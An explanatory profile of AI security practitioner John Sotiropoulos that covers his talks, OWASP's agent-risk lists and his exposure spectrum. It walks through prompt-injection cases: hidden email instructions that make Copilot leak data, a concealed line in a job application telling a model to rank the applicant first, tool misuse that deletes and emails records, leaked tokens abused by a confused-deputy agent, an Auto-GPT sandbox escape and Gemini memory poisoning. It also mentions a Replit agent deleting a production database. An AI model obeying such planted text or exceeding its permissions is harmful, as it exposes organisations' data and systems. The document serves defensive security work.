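# John Sotiropoulos's talks and interviews on AI security practice, 2023 to 2026

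## Who John Sotiropoulos is and where he has spoken

John Sotiropoulos is a UK-based security practitioner who specialises in protecting AI systems. He co-leads the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit community that publishes security guidance and ranked lists of risks. He also wrote a 2024 textbook on attacks against AI and the UK government's guide to putting its AI security code into practice. His talks and interviews since 2025 deal mostly with AI agents, and he aims them at the developers, security architects and heads of corporate security who have to secure them.

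### LLMs, agents and OWASP's lists

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is software that uses an LLM to plan several steps and carries them out with tools, such as an email account, a database or a program that runs code. In *Agentic Security*, his slides for a talk at the US standards agency NIST, Sotiropoulos (2026) puts these systems in rough order of development. Consumer chatbots came first, with little connected to them. Companies then built chatbots that look up the firm's own documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Next came single agents, then groups of agents in which a central one assigns the work, and finally agents that use other people's agents and tools over the internet. The last kind depends on shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to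 outside tools and data.

Prompt injection, the attack that comes up most often in this field, uses text to make an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions that override the ones the operator gave the model (the system prompt). In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later. For example, if a firm uses an LLM to sort job applications, an applicant could add a line in white text on a white page telling the model to rank them first. This may work without the applicant breaking into any system or stealing a password.

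Nobody has a reliable fix. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, explained why at a London summit in June 2026 (Infosecurity Europe, 2026). An LLM processes all its input as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), so there is no dependable way to give the operator's words more authority than a stranger's. The result is usually a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent can take an action that nobody authorised.

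Steve Wilson founded OWASP's LLM Top 10, a list of the main risks of LLM applications. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he says that in the spring of 2023 he was collecting research papers on LLM security and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's older list for web applications, asked for a draft in the same format, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders. A volunteer team published the first edition that August.

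The 2025 edition, which Sotiropoulos reproduces in his slides, puts prompt injection first. The other entries are:

- leaks of sensitive information
- supply-chain risks, such as a tampered model from a third party
- poisoned data and models
- careless handling of what the model outputs
- excessive agency, meaning more power to act than the job needs
- leaks of the system prompt
- weaknesses in the databases behind RAG
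- misinformation
- unbounded consumption, where uncontrolled use runs up costs or takes the service down

A companion list for agents, the Agentic Top 10, followed in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

### From Kainos to Deep Cyber

Before working in AI security, Sotiropoulos was a developer, chief architect, vice-president of engineering and chief technology officer, according to a speaker biography that OWASP published for a 2025 conference. He then worked at Kainos, a UK IT firm with large public-sector contracts. British government documents of January 2025 list him as a senior security architect there, but an OWASP (2025) announcement published the same day already describes him as head of AI security. He still held that title in the autumn of 2025. By January 2026 he had left to found a consultancy, Deep Cyber, and NIST's *Agentic AI* (2026), the agency's record of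 his talk, introduces him as its founder.

He did his OWASP work alongside these jobs. He joined the core team of the LLM Top 10 in 2023, and in his slides he calls himself a founding co-lead. He also led the list's supply-chain entry. As the list grew into the wider GenAI Security Project, he joined the board, and he co-leads the Agentic Security Initiative with Ron Del Rosario of the software company SAP. His current OWASP biography also lists him as chair of the Agentic Top 10 and a member of the AI security committee at ETSI, a European standards body. He was also OWASP's lead in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST convened.

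Sotiropoulos now sells advice on AI security and also helps write its reference lists. A company that adopts the Agentic Top 10 is a plausible client for Deep Cyber, and in his January 2026 slides he invites organisations to take up an "Adoption Challenge" that comes with support, recognition and certification. This overlap is common in security, where most people who know enough to write a standard also make a living from the field. There are some checks, since OWASP gives the lists away under an open licence and an outside board reviews the initiative's work. The board includes researchers from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, but also staff of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and Zenity, which sells security for agents. It is a reasonable safeguard against technical mistakes but a weaker one against a shared interest in treating agent security as urgent, so his claims about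 urgency need evidence from outside this group.

### The UK guide and the European standard

Sotiropoulos's most official piece of work is a guide to implementing the UK's voluntary code of practice for AI security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on the code in the summer of 2024, and many respondents wanted to know how to implement it. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the department commissioned him to write the guide, and its officials and those of the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed every draft.

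DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles follow an AI system from planning to decommissioning. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* covers the same stages. In a summary by Kainos, the topics run from staff awareness and system design, through documentation of data, models and prompts, to testing, monitoring and the disposal of old models. Sotiropoulos tells audiences that the guide works through four example scenarios. He stresses that before picking any controls, an organisation should ask what type of organisation it is, how far along it is with AI, what governance it already has and which risks apply to it.

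Both documents then went to ETSI, which published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and the guide as a technical report, TR 104 128. In December 2025 ETSI issued a European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A January 2026 notice on WiredGov describes the standard as building on both earlier texts. His biographies tend to blur this history. OWASP's, for example, describes his guide as "now the ETSI EN 304 223 standard", which goes too far. The standard's requirements come from the government's code, and his guide explains how to meet them, though even that is unusual reach for one consultant's document.

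### Four layers of threat

In the NIST slides, Sotiropoulos sorts threats to AI systems into four layers. He presents three together near the start and adds the fourth, for agents, after explaining what an agent is.

Traditional attacks form the bottom layer: data theft, phishing, ransomware, denial of service, and privilege escalation, in which an intruder with a limited account gains greater permissions. AI systems are still exposed to all of these because they run on ordinary servers behind ordinary passwords.

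Above them are attacks on predictive models, which classify or forecast, such as fraud detectors. An attacker who can reach the training data can poison it so that the model learns something false. In evasion, the attacker changes the input and not the model, for example by altering a malicious file until the scanner passes it. In extraction, the attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to copy it or to recover facts about its training data.

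The third layer covers LLM risks, including prompt injection, supply-chain risks, poisoned RAG documents and public datasets, and excessive agency. It also includes hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) and non-determinism, which means a model may give different answers to the same question. Non-determinism is a particular problem for testers, because a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

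Sotiropoulos's 602-page book, *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (2024), covers the second and third layers for readers who know some Python and machine learning. Help Net Security's review describes a hands-on method in which readers build simple models and then attack them by poisoning the data, planting backdoors and tampering with the model's code. Sotiropoulos sets out defences for each class of attack, including anomaly detection, checks on where a model came from, and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of the attack. Later parts cover prompt injection and poisoning in LLMs, and the use of generative models to make deepfakes.

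Sotiropoulos lists six problems for agents, the top layer, which are tool misuse, exploits that run across several agents, abuse of identities and access rights, insecure protocols, memory poisoning, and the difficulty of scaling human oversight.

The scheme is a teaching device, and the boundaries between its layers are imprecise. Excessive agency is in the LLM layer, although it concerns what a model can do with tools, which is the subject of the layer above. Hallucination and overstretched oversight are not attacks, since they can do damage with no attacker present. The layers do show clearly that the risks accumulate. An agent contains an LLM and runs on a server, so whoever defends it also has to deal with the problems of both.

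Poisoning is a good example because it occurs in three of the four layers and gets harder to control with each one. Training data changes rarely, and usually under supervision. The documents behind a RAG chatbot change whenever somebody edits a file, and an agent may write to its own memory all day as it works. In a slide on memory, Sotiropoulos makes the related point that developers increasingly adapt an agent by changing what it remembers instead of retraining the model, which moves the risks of retraining from a controlled process into daily operation.

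### Talks and interviews

No recording or transcript of a talk from 2023 or 2024 has been found. This account of his views is therefore based on an article he co-wrote in August 2023 and, for 2024, on the book.

His dated appearances start at RSAC, a large annual security conference in San Francisco. OWASP's *RSAC 2025 Conference* (2025) lists him on a 30 April panel about securing agents with Del Rosario, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Hyrum Anderson of Cisco and Chris Hughes of the consultancy Aquia. He and Del Rosario also opened a public workshop during the conference with a ten-minute slot, according to OWASP's *Agentic Security Open Workshop* (2025).

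In late 2025 he was promoting the Agentic Top 10. He previewed it in a talk for OWASP London that, according to its abstract, would also cover his "exposure spectrum", a ranking of agent deployments by the complexity of their risks. SC Media's *Agentic Security Risks* is an interview with him from OWASP's Global AppSec USA conference in Washington, which OWASP's *Events* dates to 6 and 7 November. The list was launched in London on 10 December, at a summit that OWASP's *GenAI Security Project, Agentic AI Summit, Europe* (2025) describes as adjacent to the Black Hat Europe security conference. OWASP's invitation said the launch would be led by Sotiropoulos, the project's co-chair Scott Clinton, and Keren Katz, who co-leads the list. About 400 people came, according to OWASP's *GenAI Security Agentic Security Summit, Europe*.

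Three appearances from 2026 are on record. The NIST talk took place at the agency's cybersecurity centre in Rockville, Maryland. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) is an interview from shortly before OWASP's London summit of 4 June, where the initiative launched a research council. The latest is a half-hour slot on 25 June at a three-day AI security conference, listed in the programme Stanford (2026) published.

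Only the NIST slides and the Infosecurity Magazine interview give his views at any length in writing. The slides reproduce a lot of text that OWASP's volunteers wrote together, so they are good evidence of what he teaches but weaker evidence of which ideas were originally his. An abstract gives a talk's topic but not what he said about it. The only evidence that he spoke on the RSAC panel and at OWASP London is each event's advance programme.

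| Date | Venue | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | RSAC, San Francisco | Panel on securing agents: real threats, hype and oversight | Agenda and abstract (OWASP) |
| During RSAC 2025 | Open workshop, San Francisco | Opening remarks on the Agentic Security Initiative | Recording (OWASP) |
| Late 2025, before the December launch | OWASP London, at Amazon's offices | Preview of the Agentic Top 10 and the exposure spectrum | Abstract; the organisers promised a recording (OWASP London) |
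| 6–7 November 2025 (conference dates) | Global AppSec USA, Washington | Interview on the security risks of agents | Show notes with a biography, no transcript (SC Media) |
| 10 December 2025 | Agentic AI Security Summit, London | Launch of the Agentic Top 10 | Livestream recording (OWASP) |
| 21 January 2026 | NIST, Rockville, Maryland | Threats to agents, mitigations and open challenges | Full slides (Sotiropoulos) |
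| Shortly before 4 June 2026 | Interview ahead of Infosecurity Europe, London | The research council, and supervising agents while they run | Article with long quotations (Infosecurity Magazine) |
| 25 June 2026 | AI security conference, Stanford programme | The Agentic Top 10: real failures and enforceable defences | Video and paper (Stanford) |

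## Fitting security controls to how an organisation uses AI

Sotiropoulos has argued since 2023 that an organisation should work out how it uses AI before it chooses security controls, because risks differ with the deployment. A chatbot that can only answer questions cannot delete a database, whatever an attacker types, but an agent with the right password can. Security staff also cannot deal with every risk at once, and a team that works down a general list may spend its time on problems it does not have. It should instead identify its kind of deployment and choose controls for the risks that apply there.

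The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that the kind of deployment is a good guide to the danger and that the organisation knows what it has deployed, neither of which is always true.

### Five stages of adoption

*Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM* (Sotiropoulos and Wilson, 2023) appeared ten days after OWASP published the first LLM Top 10. It describes five stages in which a company might typically adopt generative AI and matches entries from the list to each stage.

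The company begins with a simple app that sends prompts to a public model such as ChatGPT. The model has little access to the internet or to other systems, so an attacker who injects a prompt can extract harmful text or sensitive data but not much else. The main controls are guardrails, which are programmable checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Any other program that uses the output should treat it as untrusted. The company should also read the provider's terms to check that its prompts will not become training data.

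Plugins let the model take actions such as searching the web or booking a flight. The model determines when to call a plugin and what to send it, so the app's developer has little chance to check either. Instructions hidden in a web page can therefore reach a plugin that acts with the user's access. Sotiropoulos and Wilson advise that a plugin should validate its inputs, check who is making the request and what they are allowed to do, and ask the user to confirm any sensitive action.

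At the third stage, the company connects its own documents to the chatbot through RAG. The biggest risk is now a loss of confidentiality, since the chatbot may answer a question from a file that the person asking has no right to open. The control is to enforce access rights on the document store.

Some companies go on to host a model themselves and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. This gives them control of the whole system but exposes them to poisoned models and datasets from third parties, theft or cloning of the model, and prompts designed to exhaust its computing resources. Defences include vetting suppliers, limiting the rate of requests and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Sotiropoulos and Wilson note that a company using RAG can set permissions on the documents in its database, but it is nearly impossible to set them on facts that a model memorised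 in training. A firm with confidential data therefore has a security reason to prefer RAG to fine-tuning.

The last stage is multi-step automation, in which a framework such as LangChain links several models and outside systems. Most of the LLM Top 10 applies, but the article singles out excessive agency and overreliance on the model's answers. The main control it recommends is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. It also recommends involving a person at major decision points.

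Parts of the article have dated. Its claim that models are "not currently capable of reasoning or fact-checking" is no longer true. Current models work through long problems step by step, and agents can look facts up. Models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, so the advice to check their output still applies. MCP tools have largely replaced plugins, and the 2025 LLM Top 10 has no separate entries for plugin design or model theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third in the 2026 edition.

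The order of the stages is the part that has held up least well. Sotiropoulos and Wilson expected companies to move from simple uses to complex ones, with automation last because it would take time to mature. But a company that has gone through none of the earlier stages can now buy an agent that writes and runs code.

The premise has support outside OWASP. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Securing generative AI*, a 2024 study written with Amazon Web Services, sorts risks by three ways of adopting AI: buying a product with AI in it, building on a provider's model, and training a model from scratch. With a bought product, the provider secures the model, its training data and the infrastructure. A customer who builds on a provider's model takes on much more of that work.

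### Eight levels of exposure

By January 2026 Sotiropoulos had replaced the path with a scale. His exposure spectrum covers only agents. It places each kind of deployment at one of eight levels, with a rating, a reason and the entries of the Agentic Top 10 that deserve most attention. Those entries are:

- ASI01, hijacking of the agent's goal
- ASI02, misuse of tools
- ASI03, abuse of identity and privileges
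- ASI04, supply-chain weaknesses
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
- ASI06, poisoned memory or context
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of people's trust in the agent
- ASI10, rogue agents

The table keeps the order in which Sotiropoulos gives the entries for each level.

| Deployment | Example | Rating | Reason | ASI entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
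| Assistant embedded in a vendor's product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Low | Limited to manipulation and data leaks | 01, 06, 09 |
| Agent integrated with company systems | Salesforce Einstein, SAP Joule | Low to medium | Data exposure, with responsibility shared between vendor and customer | 01, 02, 03, 09 |
| AI coding tool | Replit, Cursor | Low to medium | Runs code or automates tasks with local privileges and limited isolation | 01, 02, 05, 10, 09 |
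| Agent built by staff on a low-code platform | Power Automate flows | Medium to high | Privilege and code-execution risks | 01, 02, 03, 05, 09 |
| Single agent built in-house | Internal LangChain agent | Medium to high | Needs local governance and sandboxing | 01, 02, 03, 05, 06, 09, 10 |
| Agent extended with outside tools | Agent using third-party MCP tools | High | Supply-chain and impersonation risks | 04, 02, 09, 03, 07 |
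| Several agents inside one organisation | Specialised agents that coordinate | High | Failures that cascade, and tampering with the meaning of messages | 07, 08, 06, 03, 10 |
| Federated agents across organisations | Network using A2A, an agent-to-agent protocol | Critical | Systemic compromise across the federation | 07, 08, 04, 03, 10 |

The rating generally rises as an organisation has to control more itself or trust more outsiders. A firm that builds its own agent has to set the limits that a vendor would mostly set for an embedded assistant. If that agent uses outside tools, somebody else can change its behaviour after the firm has tested it. When there are several agents, one agent's false output becomes the next one's input. In a federation, there may be no single organisation that can see the whole chain.

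The advance abstract for his OWASP London talk describes the spectrum as a map of "risk and control relevance". The NIST version maps only the risks, so readers have to look up the controls under each entry. It also leaves out most of the questions from his UK guide, such as what governance an organisation already has.

### From a vendor's assistant to a firm's own agent

Suppose an insurer uses Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise claims letters. Under the spectrum, it has three risks to consider: hidden text in a letter could steer the assistant, false information could contaminate its memory or the material it reads, and staff could trust a wrong summary.

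The insurer then builds its own claims agent. The agent reads each claim, looks up the policy, updates the record and gets repair prices from an MCP tool that another company runs. On the spectrum this is an agent extended with outside tools, which adds four risks:

- An attacker may get the agent to misuse a tool, for example by changing the wrong records.
- The agent holds credentials that an attacker can exploit.
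- The pricing company, or someone who breaks into it, can alter the tool.
- An impostor can pose as the pricing service.

Sotiropoulos's slides include a control for each of these. The insurer should restrict what each tool can do, issue credentials that work only for one workflow, keep the outside tool at a fixed version and run it in a sandbox, and make the two sides authenticate each other.

The list at this level no longer includes goal hijacking and poisoned memory, although the insurer is more exposed to both than before. Its agent still reads letters from strangers, and now it also reads the output of a third party's tool. It makes sense to treat the agent as an in-house agent too and combine the two rows. That restores the two missing risks and adds code execution and rogue behaviour, so the insurer has to deal with nine of the ten entries, all except cascading failures.

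So the spectrum saves a Copilot customer a lot of work and the builder of a complex agent very little. The order of the entries may help, since supply-chain weaknesses come first, out of numerical order, for agents with outside tools. But the slide has no note saying that the order is a ranking or that rows should be combined.

### Copilot and coding tools near the bottom

The ratings also seem inconsistent with the rest of the talk. Sotiropoulos uses Copilot to illustrate a leak of company data that required no click from the victim, and a Replit coding agent to illustrate the deletion of a production database. Yet Copilot has the lowest rating on the scale, and coding tools are only one step above it.

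Sotiropoulos's scale mixes complexity with severity. He labels the row "Risk Complexity", but "limited to manipulation and data leaks" describes consequences, and security teams normally use "critical" for severity. The Copilot rating is reasonable as a measure of complexity, because the leak involved one assistant, one vendor and one user's permissions, and the vendor could fix the flaw for all its customers. An attack on a federated network might be much harder to trace or stop, even if it did less damage. But severity also depends on the organisation, and a data leak may be about the worst thing that can happen to a hospital or a law firm.

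The rating for coding tools is hard to defend, even as a measure of complexity. Sotiropoulos justifies it by the tools' local privileges and limited isolation, but he rates low-code agents higher for nearly the same reason, "privilege and code execution risks".

Later evidence also suggests that coding tools deserve early attention. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises a June 2026 OWASP report in which coding agents account for most of the new attack data. Some of that reflects popularity, since 28 of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks are coding agents, so the data do not show that a typical coding agent is more dangerous than a typical low-code one. But a security team has to deal with the total number of attacks, and a team that reviewed agents in order of their ratings would reach its coding tools late. The spectrum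 is better used to decide which risks to examine in a given agent. Deciding which agent to examine first also requires knowing what data each one can read and what it can destroy.

### The June 2026 grid

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, the report that Help Net Security summarised, introduced a grid that fills some of these gaps. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, presented it at the London summit in June 2026, and Sotiropoulos spoke in support of it. One side of the grid has six tiers of adoption, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as follows:

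- AT0: shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval
- AT1: an assistant embedded in a vendor's product
- AT2: an AI platform connected to the organisation's data but unable to run arbitrary code
- AT3: an agent that staff assemble on a low-code platform
- AT4: an agent that writes and runs code
- AT5: a custom agent built in-house

The other side has four levels of governance. At level 0 the organisation has not recognised that agents bring risks of their own. At level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits on what agents may do. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human approval of high-impact decisions, though monitoring is only periodic. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, switches to stop an agent, and policies that software enforces.

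An organisation finds the grid cell that matches its agent and its governance. Green means that the governance is adequate, yellow that security teams may not see everything the agent does, and red that the governance is inadequate for the deployment. An organisation in a yellow or red cell can invest in controls designed for agents, or it can cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. In the 2023 argument, the company picks a use of AI and the controls follow. The second option lets a company that cannot afford those controls change the use instead.

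The grid also reverses the spectrum's order by placing agents that run code above low-code agents. The tiers measure adoption, so this is not strictly a ranking of danger, but an organisation that follows the grid will examine its coding tools more closely. The grid is less precise at the top. Infosecurity Magazine describes the axis as extending to multi-agent and federated systems, but the six listed tiers stop at custom agents. The grid would place the insurer's claims agent in AT5 with or without the outside pricing tool, while the spectrum distinguishes between the two cases.

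Sotiropoulos presented the grid partly as a remedy for too much advice, including OWASP's own. "There is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again," he told the summit. He recommended that organisations find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest work those agents do, and then choose between better controls and tighter limits. He also called it a vulnerability when people avoid using AI. OWASP has kept publishing since then. Its *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders, came out in November 2026.

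At the same summit, Lloyds Banking Group said it had first deployed AI where the value was high and the risk limited, according to Infosecurity Europe. This doesn't conflict with Sotiropoulos's approach, because Lloyds was choosing what to deploy first, while he was discussing which agents already running to secure first.

### The figures on business pressure

Sotiropoulos uses a slide of survey figures to support the premise that security teams cannot keep up. The slide names no sources, though most of the figures match published surveys. Several look weaker once traced.

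He reports that 70% of senior executives put innovation before security, although 84% call security important, and that only 24% of generative AI projects "are being secured". The 70% and 24% match a study by the IBM Institute for Business Value, which surveyed 200 US-based executives in the third quarter of 2023. In that study, the 24% is the share of projects with some security component, and 82% of executives, not 84%, called secure and trustworthy AI essential. The 84% may come from an October 2023 IBM release, but there it is the share who planned to favour security products for generative AI over conventional ones. IBM and Amazon both sell such products.

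The figures on tired security staff are more relevant to the premise. They match *A quarter of cybersecurity leaders want to quit* (2024), a release from the security company BlackFog. Silicon Republic reports that the survey covered 400 IT decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 98% worked beyond their contracted hours, averaging nine extra hours a week, and 24% were actively looking for another job. The slide's "93% citing stress" applies only to those who were considering leaving.

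Two more figures concern unapproved use, which matters because a firm can't place an agent on any scale until it knows the agent exists. According to the slide, 55% of employees use AI tools without approval. The figure probably comes from Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work*, an October 2023 survey of more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries. Only 28% of them used generative AI at work, and just over half of that group (55%, according to The Decoder) did so without approval. If that is the source, about 15% of all employees used AI without approval.

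The slide also puts the share of staff uploading sensitive data at 48%. This matches Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI Over Privacy* (2024), in which 48% admitted to entering non-public company information. However, Cisco surveyed 2,600 privacy and security professionals rather than staff in general. HCAMag's *Nearly half of organisations entering employee info into GenAI* gives a figure of 42% for the following year's edition of the survey. Another possible source is a KPMG and University of Melbourne study of 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. TechInformed reports that nearly half of the employees in that study admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive information.

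Most of these surveys were more than a year old when Sotiropoulos showed the slide in January 2026, and the IBM and Salesforce data dated from 2023, before most companies had any agents. They are reasonable evidence that unapproved use is common and that security staff are stretched, but poor evidence of the extent of either in 2026. Lloyds has tried to deal with unknown agents through an internal marketplace, where it registers and governs all its agents.

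## How agents cause harm with access they legitimately hold

An organisation that knows which agents it runs still has to decide what each one may do. It normally relies on access control, in which a password or token identifies the user and a set of permissions determines what that user can read or change. Sotiropoulos's central claim about agents is that an attacker can cause harm without breaking these controls. The agent already has permission to open files or delete records, so the attacker plants text that makes it do so when it shouldn't.

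In the launch post for the Agentic Top 10, and a month later in the NIST slides, Sotiropoulos argues that agents can cause harm with access they legitimately hold. The slide on tool misuse describes legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". Each step passes its permission check, but the combination causes damage. He writes that zero trust, in which systems check each request instead of trusting whoever is already on the network, "still matters but alone is not enough". He would add least privilege designed for agents, checks on the content they read, monitoring of how people use them, and separation of duties, so that no agent can complete a sensitive process alone.

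### The making of the Agentic Top 10

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had been publishing guidance since February 2025, starting with a catalogue of threats to agents and ways to reduce them. According to OWASP's *Agentic Security Top 10 Global Kickoff Presentation*, volunteers met online and in London, Las Vegas, Athens and Tel Aviv to begin condensing that catalogue into a top ten. A public consultation followed. Sotiropoulos lists NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Financial Conduct Authority, Airbus, JPMorgan and Microsoft among the participants.

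OWASP (2025) said in its 10 December press release that the Top 10 for Agentic Applications took more than a year of work by more than 100 contributors. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), mentions hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The London launch included panels on governance, academic research and adversarial testing, and a session on how Amazon's cloud business planned to use the list.

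The names below are those published in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (Berenstein, 2025). Sotiropoulos's slides still use release candidate wording in places, where ASI06 is "Memory & Context Injection". The incidents come from the launch post.

| Entry | Published name | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Amazon Q |
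| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution (RCE) | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | None |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Replit |

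Four of the list's ten entries have no named incident, and EchoLeak, the best-known case, was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence for the list as a whole when they say "these are not theoretical risks" and call them the lived experience of the first companies to adopt agents. The first six entries mostly concern what an agent can reach and what it reads, so preventive controls matter most for those, while supervision matters more for the last four.

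### EchoLeak and the hidden email

In the example on Sotiropoulos's slide for ASI01, an attacker sends a company an email with instructions hidden in the thread. An employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot reads the hidden instructions to reply with the whole conversation and earlier attachments, and sends them outside the company. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never clicks on anything.

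Sotiropoulos labels this a "variant" of EchoLeak, and it differs from the original in how the data gets out. Researchers at Aim Security found the original flaw, and the attack they describe also begins with an email from a stranger (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Copilot looks up an employee's emails and files to answer questions, so it could retrieve the attacker's email alongside confidential documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker. Copilot could not send emails on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

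The difference matters to a defender because taking away an agent's ability to send email would stop the attack on the slide but not the original, in which displaying an answer leaked the data. Few administrators would think of displaying an answer as a permission.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and said no customers were affected.

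The case supports Sotiropoulos's claim in one respect, because Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model act on trusted data without the user's consent. In a blog post, Willison (2025) describes a broader pattern he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft.

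The attack is harder to use for teaching customers what to do. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented it. A company that restricted which files each employee could open would have had less data at risk, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw. Reddy and Gujral recommend that vendors keep outside emails separate from internal documents when assembling a prompt. They add that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers exclude external messages in some contexts, though this makes the assistant less useful because it may miss relevant information.

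### Tools and tokens

The slide for ASI02 describes an MCP tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies input that makes the agent treat current records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses an email tool it is allowed to use to send the summary, with the affected data, to an outsider.

The fault is mostly in the tool, because its designer let the model decide what counts as "old", and an attacker can influence the model. Sotiropoulos recommends strictly limiting the scope of each tool and requiring approval for individual actions. Here, the deletion tool could be restricted to records past a date fixed in its code, and the email tool to addresses inside the company. The agent might still make the wrong request, but the tool would reject it.

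ASI03 concerns the credentials that agents use with their tools. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, a string that works like a password, so that it can manage code repository settings. While handing over a task, it leaks the token to a less trusted agent that coordinates work. An attacker sends that second agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public.

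Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. GitHub accepts the request because the token is valid. The agent should not have obeyed a stranger, and it should never have held the credential. The second problem is easier to fix. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens that work only within one workflow, and systems that keep checking authorisation as the work proceeds. The coordinating agent could not use a token tied to the original settings task.

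That would not cover every confused deputy. In Berenstein's example, a low-privilege agent passes a plausible instruction to a finance agent, which makes a payment without checking what the user originally asked for. Because no credential leaks, the finance agent has to check who is behind the request and whether that person is allowed to make it.

Sotiropoulos describes identity and trust models for agents as "emerging but immature". In his assessment, agent registries have strong standards but weak implementations, and the products that add auditing and policy enforcement are proprietary and incomplete. A firm that wants to follow his advice on credentials may therefore have trouble finding a product that applies it to agents from several vendors.

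### Outside components and generated code

ASI04 covers the third-party components an agent uses. Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests (records whose origin can be verified), inventories of AI components, pinned versions, and sandboxes for third-party MCP tools. These controls address only part of the problem, tampering with the component itself.

In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants text in the metadata that a GitHub tool handles. When the tool returns that text, the agent mistakes it for guidance on what to do next and carries out GitHub operations with its own credentials. This can happen even when the tool is genuine, signed and on the approved version, so limiting the agent's credentials would prevent more harm than checking the tool.

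The Amazon Q incident is closer to a classic supply-chain attack, although it is listed in the launch post under tool misuse. In an article in AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue*, Sotiropoulos and six OWASP colleagues describe a July 2025 update to the coding assistant that reportedly contained a malicious prompt, which had entered through an open-source repository. The update reached users through the official update path, so checking its signature would not necessarily have exposed the prompt. Customers who stayed on a fixed version would have had time to examine the update or hear that something was wrong.

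The other two incidents in the article fit less well with his central claim that an attacker need not break an agent's permissions. One involved a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building agents, and the other a flaw in an MCP server for the design program Figma. Each flaw let an outsider run commands without logging in or manipulating a model, and attackers used the Langflow flaw to spread a botnet. Both were conventional software vulnerabilities, made more dangerous by their proximity to an agent's tools and credentials, and the main remedy was conventional patching.

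Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI05 with a demonstration on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, and credits it to the firm Positive Security. The agent browses a web page as part of a routine task and finds instructions on it to download and run a script. It runs the script inside a Docker container, a partly isolated environment, but the script exploits a misconfiguration to escape and run on the host machine. Sotiropoulos recommends a sandbox as the control, but Auto-GPT's container was already a kind of sandbox. A sandbox therefore has to be configured on the assumption that hostile code will run inside it, and it should hold no valuable credentials.

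### Memory as retraining by other means

In the example for ASI06, an attacker writes text to plant in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini. The planted text changes the facts and instructions that Gemini later retrieves, so weeks afterwards it may give wrong answers or do what the attacker wants. A permission check would find nothing suspicious, because by then an ordinary user is making a routine request.

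Sotiropoulos says that adapting agents through memory moves the risks of retraining into daily operation. A team that fine-tunes a model chooses the data, tests the result and can keep the old version if the new one misbehaves. An agent that learns through memory can change its behaviour between one task and the next, using material that nobody selected, so the tests a company ran before release may no longer reflect how the agent behaves.

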